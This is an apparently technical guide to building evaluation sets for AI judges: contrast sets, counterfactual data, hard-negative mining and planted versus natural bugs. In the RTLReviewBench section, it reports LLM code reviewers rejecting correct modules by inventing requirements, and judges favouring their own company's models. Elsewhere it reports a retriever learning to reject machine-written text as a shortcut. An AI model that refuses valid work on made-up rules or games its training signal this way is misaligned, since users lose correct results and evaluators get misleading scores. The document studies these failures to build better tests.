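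One of their datasets asks which of two events happened first. The original item reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Another edit moves the "once" clause to the front of the sentence, which changes neither the order of events nor the correct answer. The second kind of edit exposes a model that changes its answer whenever the text changes.

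They recommend the following procedure:

1. The people who made the dataset list the abilities that it should test.
2. They draw items at random from the test set.
3. They edit each item in ways that target the listed abilities, changing as little as possible so that any accidental clues in the original stay in place.
4. They work out the correct label for each edited item and record which ability it targets.

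The edited examples should test what the original dataset was meant to test, without adding a new kind of difficulty. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Edits to the grammatical parsing dataset took 10 to 15 minutes each because few sentences could be changed in the required way.

The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The last column of the table gives the percentage of sets in which the model got every item right, including the original.

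| Dataset | Task | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
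| DROP | Numerical questions about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on who a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The drops range from about 5 points to more than 25. The datasets use different measures of success, so the rows don't show which task is hardest. All these models are obsolete, and their scores don't show how well current models would do.

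The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. They scored lower on the edited versions, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Greater difficulty could therefore explain a good part of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref, but very little of its 10-point drop on IMDb.

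### Reading the consistency score

Consistency is stricter than accuracy because one mistake fails the whole set. If an evaluator gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets all four items in a set right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With ten items per set, the figure falls to about 35%. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

Errors are rarely independent, and how they are spread across sets is informative. With 90% accuracy on sets of four, consistency (the share of sets with no mistakes) can be as high as 90%, if each set is either entirely right or entirely wrong, or as low as 60%, if no set contains more than one mistake.

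The parser in the UD English row is a good example. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits right. Its consistency was 17.3%, compared with about 30% if the errors had been independent and a minimum of 10.7% given those two scores. The parser was mostly giving the same answer to both sentences, so it got one right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a fixed preference for each combination of words and almost never took account of what followed "with". The problem doesn't show up on a standard test, where the same type of parser scores 95.7%.

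BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. Its sets contain almost five edits on average, and independent errors would have given a consistency of roughly 17%. The model achieved 59%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of passages. A developer would look for a missing ability in the first case and for unusual passages in the second.

Consistency also reveals when an evaluator gives every answer the same verdict. If each set contains one acceptable answer and three foils, an evaluator that rejects every answer is 75% accurate, but its consistency is zero.

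### Why experts edit without watching a model

Gardner and colleagues advise against speeding up the work by trying each edit on a model and keeping those it gets wrong, because the resulting test would be biased towards that model's failures. They think even seeing the model's answers while editing can introduce this bias. But they allow a tester to try a handful of edits on a model beforehand to learn which abilities are worth writing edits for.

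They also prefer to have the dataset's authors write the edits, because crowd workers may not know exactly what the dataset should test. One comparison supports this preference. They had experts edit film reviews to reverse the verdict, and an earlier team had crowd workers do the same with the same reviews. The same type of model, trained on the same data, classified 88.3% of the crowd workers' edits correctly and 84.2% of the experts'. The experts' edits exposed more errors, but the gap is modest and comes from one dataset, so it doesn't show that crowd workers' edits are useless.

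Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful contrast set has "solely negative predictive power", meaning it can reveal a misplaced boundary but can't confirm a correct one, because nobody can label every input near the original. For the same reason, they describe consistency as an upper bound on how well the model matches the true boundary, and adding more edits can only lower that bound.

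For a judge that grades answers about medicines, a contrast set might start from a correct answer that recommends 50 mg twice a day with food and warns about alcohol. One edit changes the dose to 500 mg, a second changes "with food" to "on an empty stomach", and a third deletes the alcohol warning. A fourth replaces "twice a day" with "every 12 hours", which should not change the verdict.

### Training on edited examples

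Small edits that reveal what a model has missed can also be used to train it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this before contrast sets appeared, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and vice versa, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

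A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of the rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. Trained only on rewritten reviews, it got 91% of those right and 58% of the originals. Trained on both, it got 84% of the originals and 87% of the rewrites right. The classifier trained on originals had learned that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. Crowd workers kept these words when they rewrote a review to reverse its verdict, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label.

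Training on the combined data usually improved accuracy on other kinds of text too. With the same number of training examples, the accuracy of BERT, a stronger language model of the period, rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts. But BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the rewriting had left detectable traces.

Results on SNLI were worse. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust. Because writing an edit takes a crowd worker about as long as writing a new example, the paper found no obvious value in collecting edits for training, though it still recommended them for tests.

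Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one example, the premise says that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An annotator changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. The word "two" now appears in one example of each label, so a model trained on the pair learns that "two" is irrelevant. But the annotator could also have created a contradiction by changing "two" to "three".

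The edit has the same effect on "two" as it had on "horror" in the film reviews. Training on such pairs removes the influence of everything the annotators left unchanged, including features that determine the answer. Joshi and He prove this for a simple linear model in which some features determine the label and others are only correlated with it. In their setting, if the edits cover less than about 77% of the true signal, a model trained on them makes larger errors on new data than one trained without edits.

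They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa, another language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits. The table gives the accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
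| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and reduced it on negation by 14. Training on phrase swaps did less damage, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. Some of these averages varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

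When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy rose on MNLI, a different dataset for the same task. Adding more edits of the existing types did not help in the same way. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results on MNLI than edited data.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Annotators often create a contradiction by adding "not", so contradictions made up an even larger share of the sentences with a negation. On test items with a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored about 8 points lower than those trained on ordinary data.

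These experiments used classifiers much smaller than today's reward models, and a larger model probably has more knowledge from its earlier training that a few narrow edits would not erase. But a reward model of any size learns from its training pairs only about the features that differ within them, so a developer who trains on edits should add new types of edit before adding more of the same type, and should mix in ordinary pairs.

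Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed larger edits to get more varied examples. Their system reversed a review's sentiment while keeping the text broadly similar to the original. In some settings, these looser rewrites were better training data for sentiment classifiers than minimal edits made by people. They would be less useful as test items, because each pair differs in many ways and a tester can't tell which difference the classifier responded to.

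### Letting a language model write the edits

Gardner and colleagues doubted in 2020 that software could write most contrast sets, because a program usually needs to be able to do a task already to edit a text so that the correct answer changes. MultiBLiMP avoids this problem by using linguists' annotations, but few tasks have similar annotations. The objection is now much weaker for tasks that language models can do well.

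*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit 1,500 SNLI test items, 500 with each label. Gemini edited each item twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, which gave 3,000 edits. It was instructed to change as little as possible. The researchers reviewed a random tenth by hand and judged the quality consistently high, so they decided against checking the labels with a second model. If a developer uses such a check to discard every edit on which the second model disagrees with the intended label, the edits that models find hardest will be among the first removed.

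Asking an evaluator to write its own foils is riskier. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models can change an input just enough to change their own answer. The researchers took small tables containing every combination of a few features, turned each row into a sentence, and recorded the model's prediction for each. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, so they could check whether each edit crossed it and whether a smaller one would have been enough. They conclude that the models' edits are unreliable. The result doesn't rule out using a model to write wrong answers, because the model's own boundary may differ from the correct one. It does mean that a judge's account of what would change its verdict is poor evidence of which errors it misses.

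The method itself could be useful for testing a judge on a narrow question. Five doses, four age groups and three kidney conditions make only 60 combinations, so a developer can run all of them and compare the judge's verdicts with a pharmacist's.

For anything larger, someone has to check a sample of the edits by hand. A developer who reads 300 random edits and finds none mislabelled can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the edits are mislabelled. The rate needs to be low if the test scores consistency, because one mislabelled item makes an evaluator that judges every item correctly fail the whole set. If 3% of edits are mislabelled and each set contains four of them, a perfect evaluator will fail about 11% of the sets.

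## Mining hard foils from existing data

Editing examples by hand is slow, and an editor can introduce only the errors they think of. Another way to get foils is to search existing data for items that look like the right answer but aren't. Developers of search models call this hard-negative mining because they call foils "negatives", and hard negatives are the ones that closely resemble the correct item.

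These search models, called retrievers, turn a query and every passage in a collection into embeddings, then rank the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Developers train a retriever on queries, each paired with a passage labelled as relevant and some foils. The collection may contain millions of passages, so developers have to choose a few as foils.

### How strongly each foil pulls on the model

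Let s⁺ be the similarity between the query and the correct passage, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the similarities between the query and the foils. Most retrievers learn by minimising the contrastive loss

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a positive number that the developer sets. The fraction in brackets is the correct passage's softmax share, and each foil has a share too:

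pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ))

The derivative of L with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ/τ, so training pushes each foil away from the query in proportion to pᵢ. With one foil, the fraction in the loss is the Bradley–Terry probability with the scores divided by τ.

Suppose the correct passage scores 0.8, a hard foil scores 0.7, an easy foil scores 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Passage | Similarity s | exp(s/0.1) | Softmax share |
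|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 2,981 | 73.1% |
| Hard foil | 0.7 | 1,097 | 26.9% |
| Easy foil | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.07% |

The hard foil has about 400 times as much influence as the easy one (e⁶ ≈ 403). This ratio grows as the temperature falls, and at 0.05 it would be about 160,000.

Using many easy foils can partly make up for this. Developers usually get random foils by reusing the correct passages for the other questions in a training batch. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) increased the number of these foils from 511 to 4,095 per question, which raised its retriever's MRR@10 on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions from Bing, from 32.4 to 33.3. MRR@10 scores each question as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. The figures here are averages over all questions, multiplied by 100. Adding four filtered hard foils per question raised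 the average to 36.4.

### Where mined foils come from

Random foils are almost always wrong and off topic, so a retriever trained on them learns little more than to recognise the topic. To find harder foils, developers often use BM25, an old formula that scores passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. A retriever trained on these harder foils has to learn that sharing words with the query is not enough to make a passage relevant.

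Developers can also collect foils from the wrong passages that a trained retriever ranks highly. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes how they repeat this process. They train a retriever, use it to collect new foils, discard it, and train another from scratch on these harder foils. They continue until performance stops improving, with each round focusing on the previous retriever's mistakes.

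Recent methods combine foils from several sources. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to find the right "skill" (a reusable file of instructions for a coding agent) among about 80,000. They paired each query with ten foils.

| Source | Foils per query | What the model has to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings (from the 50 nearest skills) | 4 | The required function from a closely related one |
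| Shared keywords (from the same 50) | 3 | The same function from the same vocabulary |
| Same category | 2 | The required function from others in its field |
| Different category | 1 | The right field from an unrelated one |

The mixture is less varied than it looks, because seven of the ten foils come from the list of 50 that a single embedding model produced. A skill that this model wrongly rated as unrelated could enter the mixture only through the last two rows.

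One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a foil. The correct skill transcribes audio on the user's own computer and adds timestamps, and an alternative in the collection is a general cloud service that transcribes uploaded files. The alternative is wrong if the recording is confidential or the user needs timestamps, but it might work well for someone who just wants a transcript.

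### Why the closest foils are often mislabelled

Mining finds passages that resemble the correct one but aren't labelled as relevant, and some of these may also be correct. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled as relevant per question, because nobody could read them all. Qu and colleagues examined the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant.

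Using such passages as foils without checking them lowered the retriever's score from 33.3 to 26.0. The loss function makes the problem worse by pushing hardest against a passage that the retriever correctly ranked highly. In the worked example, a mislabelled foil that scores 0.8, the same as the correct passage, is pushed down 2.7 times as strongly as the real hard foil, which scores 0.7.

Their remedy was a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a passage together instead of embedding them separately. It judges relevance better but is too slow to run on a whole collection. They kept only the foils that it rejected with high confidence, which gave the score of 36.4. For a question about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top-ranked "foil" before filtering was a passage that named the Thompson test, the correct answer. After filtering, it was a study that used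 ultrasound to measure children's tendons, which is certainly wrong but also much easier to reject.

Unfiltered foils do not always hurt. *Condenser* (2021) reports that unfiltered mined foils improved both its own retriever and an ordinary one that had not done the mining. The paper conjectures that the foils were better because a better retriever had mined them. Both results come from models that are now obsolete, but it is still unclear when filtering is necessary.

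### Present filters and what they discard

The crudest filter skips the top of the list. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish search model, ignores the ten highest-ranked candidates for each query and then drops any whose similarity is above 0.95. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, proposed a cut-off that depends on the correct item, which *NV-Embed* (2024) writes as

maximum foil score = correct item's score × 0.95

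If the correct item scores 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to train a family of models for finding document pages. The largest model ranked first on its main benchmark in February 2026.

The rule takes little compute, but it measures similarity rather than correctness, so it can discard useful foils and keep correct answers. Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened, and the correct passage scores 0.80. A copy of the passage with 1869 changed to 1896 might score 0.79. The rule would discard it, although it is the only foil that an evaluator can't reject without checking the date. An article on Egypt's debts that mentions the right year in passing might score 0.70 and stay in the data, mislabelled as a foil.

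Comparing the candidates' text with the correct item's catches a different kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues removed candidates that had the same name as a correct skill, largely overlapping text or a nearly identical embedding. These checks removed about 10% of their mined foils, and the embedding check accounted for only 326 of the 39,065 removals. The share of queries for which the retriever ranked a correct skill first rose from 61.3% to 65.3%. That is a difference of about three of the 75 test queries, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

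A reranker, a model that rescores a short list of candidates, can replace the embedding model's similarity with a better-informed score. *Reason to Contrast* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose foils for a retriever that handles images, videos and documents. They argue that an embedding model trained on the same data gives biased judgments of which candidates are wrong. Their reranker instead used descriptions written by a larger model, and they discarded candidates that scored above 95% of the correct item's score. The retriever averaged 73.7 on the benchmark without hard foils, 73.3 with foils drawn at random from the retrieved candidates, 74.0 with foils selected by an embedding model, and 74.3 with foils selected by the reranker. Weighting the foils by the reranker's scores raised the average to 74.7. The order of these results supports their argument, but the gaps are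 small.

*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) tested existing rerankers as detectors of mislabelled foils and suggests that training on datasets full of such foils may have made them less accurate. The paper's own method, RLHN, uses language models to relabel the foils instead. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites another study in which using a language model to judge relevance removed mislabelled foils more effectively than using score thresholds.

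*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relabels foils in two stages. A language model first copies out the part of each passage that helps to answer the question, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these extracts. The method also labels as correct any foil whose extract ranks above the correct passage's, and removes any foil whose extract ranks lower. Only passages with no extract remain as foils. With Qwen3-32B, the largest model used, the method relabelled an average of 1.6 of the ten foils per question as correct and removed 2.2.

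They then trained the same small retriever on each version of the data and tested it on 16 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. The scores are NDCG@10 out of 100, a measure that is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of mined foils | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8 |
| 95% rule, with a reranker's scores | 51.1 |
| RLHN | 51.5 |
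| ARHN with Qwen3-32B | 52.1 |
| ARHN with Qwen3-8B | 50.1 |

The smallest model made the data worse. It relabelled or removed seven of every ten foils, probably including many good ones. Even the largest model agreed only modestly with people about which foils were mislabelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 on 500 pairs (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So a relabelled dataset can be better for training even though many of its labels are still doubtful.

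ARHN also tends to remove passages that answer the question wrongly, leaving foils that don't answer it. Someone testing an evaluator would particularly want the wrong answers. The ranking instructions place any extract that contradicts the correct passage below that passage, and ARHN removes every foil with a lower-ranked extract. In one of the paper's examples, the correct passage gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21 units and a removed foil gives it as 10 to 21. Both passages are useful search results, but the discrepancy may be what a judge that checks numbers needs to catch.

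The opposite approach is to keep a foil only if there is a positive reason to think it wrong. *CA-HNM* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) separates three properties that mining often conflates: a candidate's closeness to the query, its lack of a "relevant" label, and its conflict with what the query requires. For the query "beginner SQL joins", a resource on advanced SQL optimisation is close but covers the wrong concept at the wrong level. The system checks candidates against a map of how concepts relate, keeps those that break a rule, and records which rule. In six of eight experimental settings, the resulting retriever scored higher on average than one trained on similarly ranked foils that had not been checked. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in four settings. The method needs a map of the subject, which many fields lack, but a tester can see from the recorded rule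 what each foil is meant to test.

### When generated foils make a model worse

Mining can only find foils that the collection already contains, so if no passage gets a date wrong, mining can't produce a foil with a wrong date. Asking a language model to write foils instead can backfire, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*.

They fine-tuned a small retriever, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. Each query came with 15 foils mined with BM25, three foils written by a strong language model, or both. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first ten results.

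| Foils | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 62.81 | 72.72 |
| 15 mined | 64.65 | 71.70 |
| Generated only | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated | 63.05 | 70.25 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, with the researchers' repairs | 66.55 | 74.09 |

Adding three generated foils to 15 mined ones lowered the average by 1.6 points. Scores rose by 0.49 points on a Chinese version of MS MARCO but fell by 3.59 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The first two rows also show a drawback of mining, which improved the order of the results compared with random foils but slightly reduced recall.

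The researchers give two explanations, the first being that many generated foils were poor. When they grouped all the texts by their embeddings, about 24% of the generated foils fell into groups that contained only generated foils. The queries, correct passages and mined foils did not separate in this way. The isolated foils tended to be generic background text, while those grouped with other kinds of text were more likely to stay on topic and get a specific detail wrong, such as the person or the year.

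The other explanation is that the retriever learned to recognise where a foil came from. Generated text has stylistic patterns, and a retriever can lower its loss by giving a low score to anything that reads as machine-written, whatever the query. Early in training, a generated foil had 1.34 times the softmax share of a mined one. By the end, its share was less than half a percent of the mined foil's, so it contributed almost nothing to training, while the mined foils were still hard.

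This fall in share could also mean that the retriever had learned to reject generic text. The near-zero scores after training on generated foils alone are better evidence of a shortcut, because a retriever that had learned about relevance from those foils should have been able to rank real passages. The analysis is weaker because Zhang and colleagues tracked the shares on the Chinese dataset, the only one of the four where the mixture helped. They also report that the gradients from generated foils stayed large and drifted in an unhelpful direction. That measurement is harder to interpret because, by the formula for the loss, a foil's gradient should shrink along with its share.

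Their repairs address both problems. A language model first lists the requirements that the correct passage meets, such as naming the right enzyme or describing events from the right year. It then writes a passage that violates exactly one of them, imitating the style of real passages from the collection. The two passages are close to a minimal pair, but at the length of a whole document. During training, an extra term in the loss spreads out the similarity scores of the generated foils, which makes it harder to tell from the scores which foils were generated.

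The new way of writing foils cut the proportion in isolated groups from 24% to 3%. On TriviaQA, the retriever scored 56.75 with mined foils alone and 59.02 with both repairs. It scored 57.61 when the better-written foils were the only repair and 57.11 when the extra term was. Without mined foils, the retriever averaged only 11.45 across the four datasets even with foils written the new way, so careful writing did not remove the need for real text.

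### From training a retriever to testing an evaluator

Foils mined from a pool of correct answers mostly test whether an evaluator can detect answers to the wrong question. Suppose a judge grades answers about medicines, and the pool holds correct answers to past questions. For a question about the adult dose of a drug, a keyword search might find an answer about how to store that drug, and an embedding search might find the adult dose of a related one. Both are true but answer a different question, so they don't test whether the judge can detect a wrong dose. To mine wrong doses, the tester needs a pool that contains them, such as answers that pharmacists have rejected.

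Filters are also riskier in a test than in training. A developer who discards a good foil during training loses little, because thousands remain. A tester who discards every candidate close to the correct answer removes the hardest items and inflates the score, while leaving mislabelled foils in lowers it. A tester should therefore use similarity scores to decide which candidates a person checks, not which ones are wrong. Candidates that turn out to be acceptable can still be used as hard positives.

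The shortcut Zhang and colleagues describe can also appear in tests. If people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the foils, an evaluator might pass by recognising the writing style. A blind baseline can help detect this.

A set mined with one model's scores is also biased for or against that model. Suppose evaluators A and B each accept 100 of 1,000 wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester who wants hard foils keeps only the 100 that A accepts, A misses all of them and B misses about ten. If a tester worried about mislabelled foils discards those 100, A misses none of the remaining 900 and B misses about 90. The first test favours B and the second favours A, although the two evaluators are equally good. For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues advised against choosing edits by watching a model fail.

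The bias matters less in training, where the aim is to fix a particular model's mistakes, and the *Condenser* result suggests that foils mined by one retriever can still help another. For a comparison between evaluators, mining with several models that are not being compared and adding some random wrong answers as foils is safer. Recording which method found each foil lets the tester score each group separately. If an evaluator does badly only on the foils one model found, the choice of that model for mining may explain the low score.

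## Choosing between planted errors and errors that models really make

An editor who changes 50 mg to 500 mg in a correct answer has planted an error, and knows both the right verdict and where the mistake is. If a model gets the dose wrong while trying to answer the question, the error is natural. It resembles the errors the evaluator will have to detect in use, but someone has to find it before it can serve as a foil.

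Finding natural errors can take much longer than planting them. If a model gets 2% of doses wrong, a pharmacist has to check about 10,000 answers to collect 200 wrong ones, which takes 500 hours at three minutes per answer. Planting 200 wrong doses at a minute each takes just over three hours.

Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, chose planting for this reason. They had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model insert one bug at a time into existing programs, producing 8,808 programs with planted bugs. They agree that natural faults would be more realistic, but considered collecting them at scale infeasible because records rarely show which code a model wrote and many codebases are closed. They checked that the edited programs had valid syntax, but not that every planted bug was plausible or that every program ran correctly. Some edited programs may therefore behave exactly as the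 originals do, which would make them mislabelled foils. A developer with test cases can avoid this by keeping an edit only if the original program passes the tests and the edited one fails.

### Early comparisons on code

OpenAI used both planted and natural errors for CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones that earlier reviewers had found in ChatGPT's code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

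A reviewer could point to each inserted bug in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across an answer. The natural set contained only bugs that a person had already noticed, so testing on it could not show whether the critic would find the ones that people overlook.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-turbo, now long out of date, appeared to be much better at detecting planted bugs than errors that language models had really made. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions that language models had written. The researchers then took 332 correct Java and Python functions that GPT-4-turbo and its predecessor had both accepted, and used a program to plant a bug in each. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the altered functions in each language.

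The comparison is biased against the natural errors, because functions that both models had already judged correctly were probably easier to understand. Another test suggests that GPT-4-turbo was also reacting to the editing itself. When the researchers edited the same functions without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. A set of planted errors therefore needs some harmless edits too, as a contrast set does.

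### Natural and planted bugs in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison using hardware code. Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog and simulate it to check that it behaves as specified. Some now ask language models to review the code before simulating it. RTLReviewBench tests these reviewers on 114 pairs of modules, which are small units of a design. Both modules in a pair are written to the same specification, but one is correct and passes its simulation tests, while the other has a bug and fails them. Language models produced 97 of the buggy modules while trying to meet the specification, and engineers planted the bugs in the other 17 by hand.

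The reviewer sees the specification and only one module, since a real reviewer has no correct version to compare it with. It must call the module correct or buggy, or abstain. This is harder than seeing a correct and a buggy module together and picking the correct one. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right verdict on both modules in 87% of pairs when it saw them separately, but picked the correct one in 97% of pairs, whichever came first, when it saw them together.

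For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a planted bug, which a program made through one small change to the correct module, such as flipping a comparison or swapping the two outcomes of a condition. Twelve models reviewed every module, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. The models missed the natural bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 (1.8%), and 10 of the 12 models missed more of the natural bugs. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug alters a single visible symbol, while a natural one sits inside code that a model generated to look right.

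Both miss rates are low, and the gap rests on few cases. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for nine of the natural misses and four of the planted ones. Without it, the gap remains (19 natural misses against 5 planted, out of 462 each), but no other model missed more than three natural bugs, so the result holds for the group but not for any single model. The verdicts also come from only 42 designs, so they provide less information than verdicts on 504 separate bugs would. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size in a single evaluator, a developer would need nearly 400 separate bugs of each kind.

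The miss rate for planted bugs also depends on the type of bug. In the full set of 50, six of the ten misses involved swapped outcomes of a condition. The models caught swapped logical operators in all 132 verdicts, so a test built only from those bugs would have recorded no misses.

The models rejected 22% of the correct modules in the natural condition and 21% in the planted one. These figures had to be close, because the correct modules were the same in both conditions and never appeared next to a bug.

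### False rejections in the same benchmark

Across all 114 pairs, the 12 models gave 1,368 verdicts on buggy modules and 1,368 on correct ones. They missed bugs 59 times but rejected correct modules 325 times. Some of the models misapplied Verilog's rules, some invented requirements that were not in the specification, and some objected to legal constructs. More realistic bugs would not have exposed these problems, since only acceptable outputs can reveal false rejections. Researchers have found a similar bias toward rejection in reviews of ordinary software.

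A model that rejects readily also misses fewer errors. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. Mahmud also had them trace the logic step by step before the verdict. The table shows the percentage of errors for seven of the models.

| Model | Missed errors, verdict first | Missed errors, reasoning first | False rejections, verdict first | False rejections, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
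| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 38.6 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 | 14.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 58.8 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 28.9 |

Reasoning before answering made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini much more accurate overall, but it also raised their miss rates about fivefold. With the default prompt, they had apparently caught some bugs only because they rejected more than half of everything they judged. Gemma 4 also improved when it reasoned first, and it didn't miss any more bugs.

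Mahmud therefore checked whether the models had rejected the buggy modules for the right reason. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each of the 1,309 explanations with both modules and the simulator's output. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges marked as false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module with a faulty reset but blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

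If a bug counts as caught only when the model also explains it correctly, the share the models missed rises from 4.3% to 9.8%. However, both judges in this audit favoured explanations from their own company's models, by up to 9 points. Planting errors makes this kind of audit easier because the tester has a record of the correct explanation.

### Natural errors that are not errors

RTLReviewBench originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud removed six after finding that their supposedly buggy modules were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. In three of the six, the logic was right but an explicit delay made the simulated output arrive too late for the test.

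Those six pairs were 5% of the set and accounted for 59 of its 118 apparent misses. Mislabelled foils have such a large effect because a good evaluator accepts most of them and misses few real errors. If an evaluator misses 4% of real errors and accepts every mislabelled foil, its measured miss rate will be almost 9% on a set with 5% mislabelled foils (0.95 × 4% + 5%).

The artefacts also made bugs from one fine-tuned code generator seem especially hard to spot, with most reviewers missing 30–50% of them. Once Mahmud removed the three modules with delays, nine of the 12 reviewers caught all of that generator's remaining bugs. Examples labelled correct can also be mislabelled. All 12 reviewers rejected one "correct" module that contradicted its own specification.

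### Why matching the form of natural errors is not enough

A developer might try to close the gap by planting errors that look exactly like natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this while teaching small models to catch mistakes in their own working on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the worked solutions, and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

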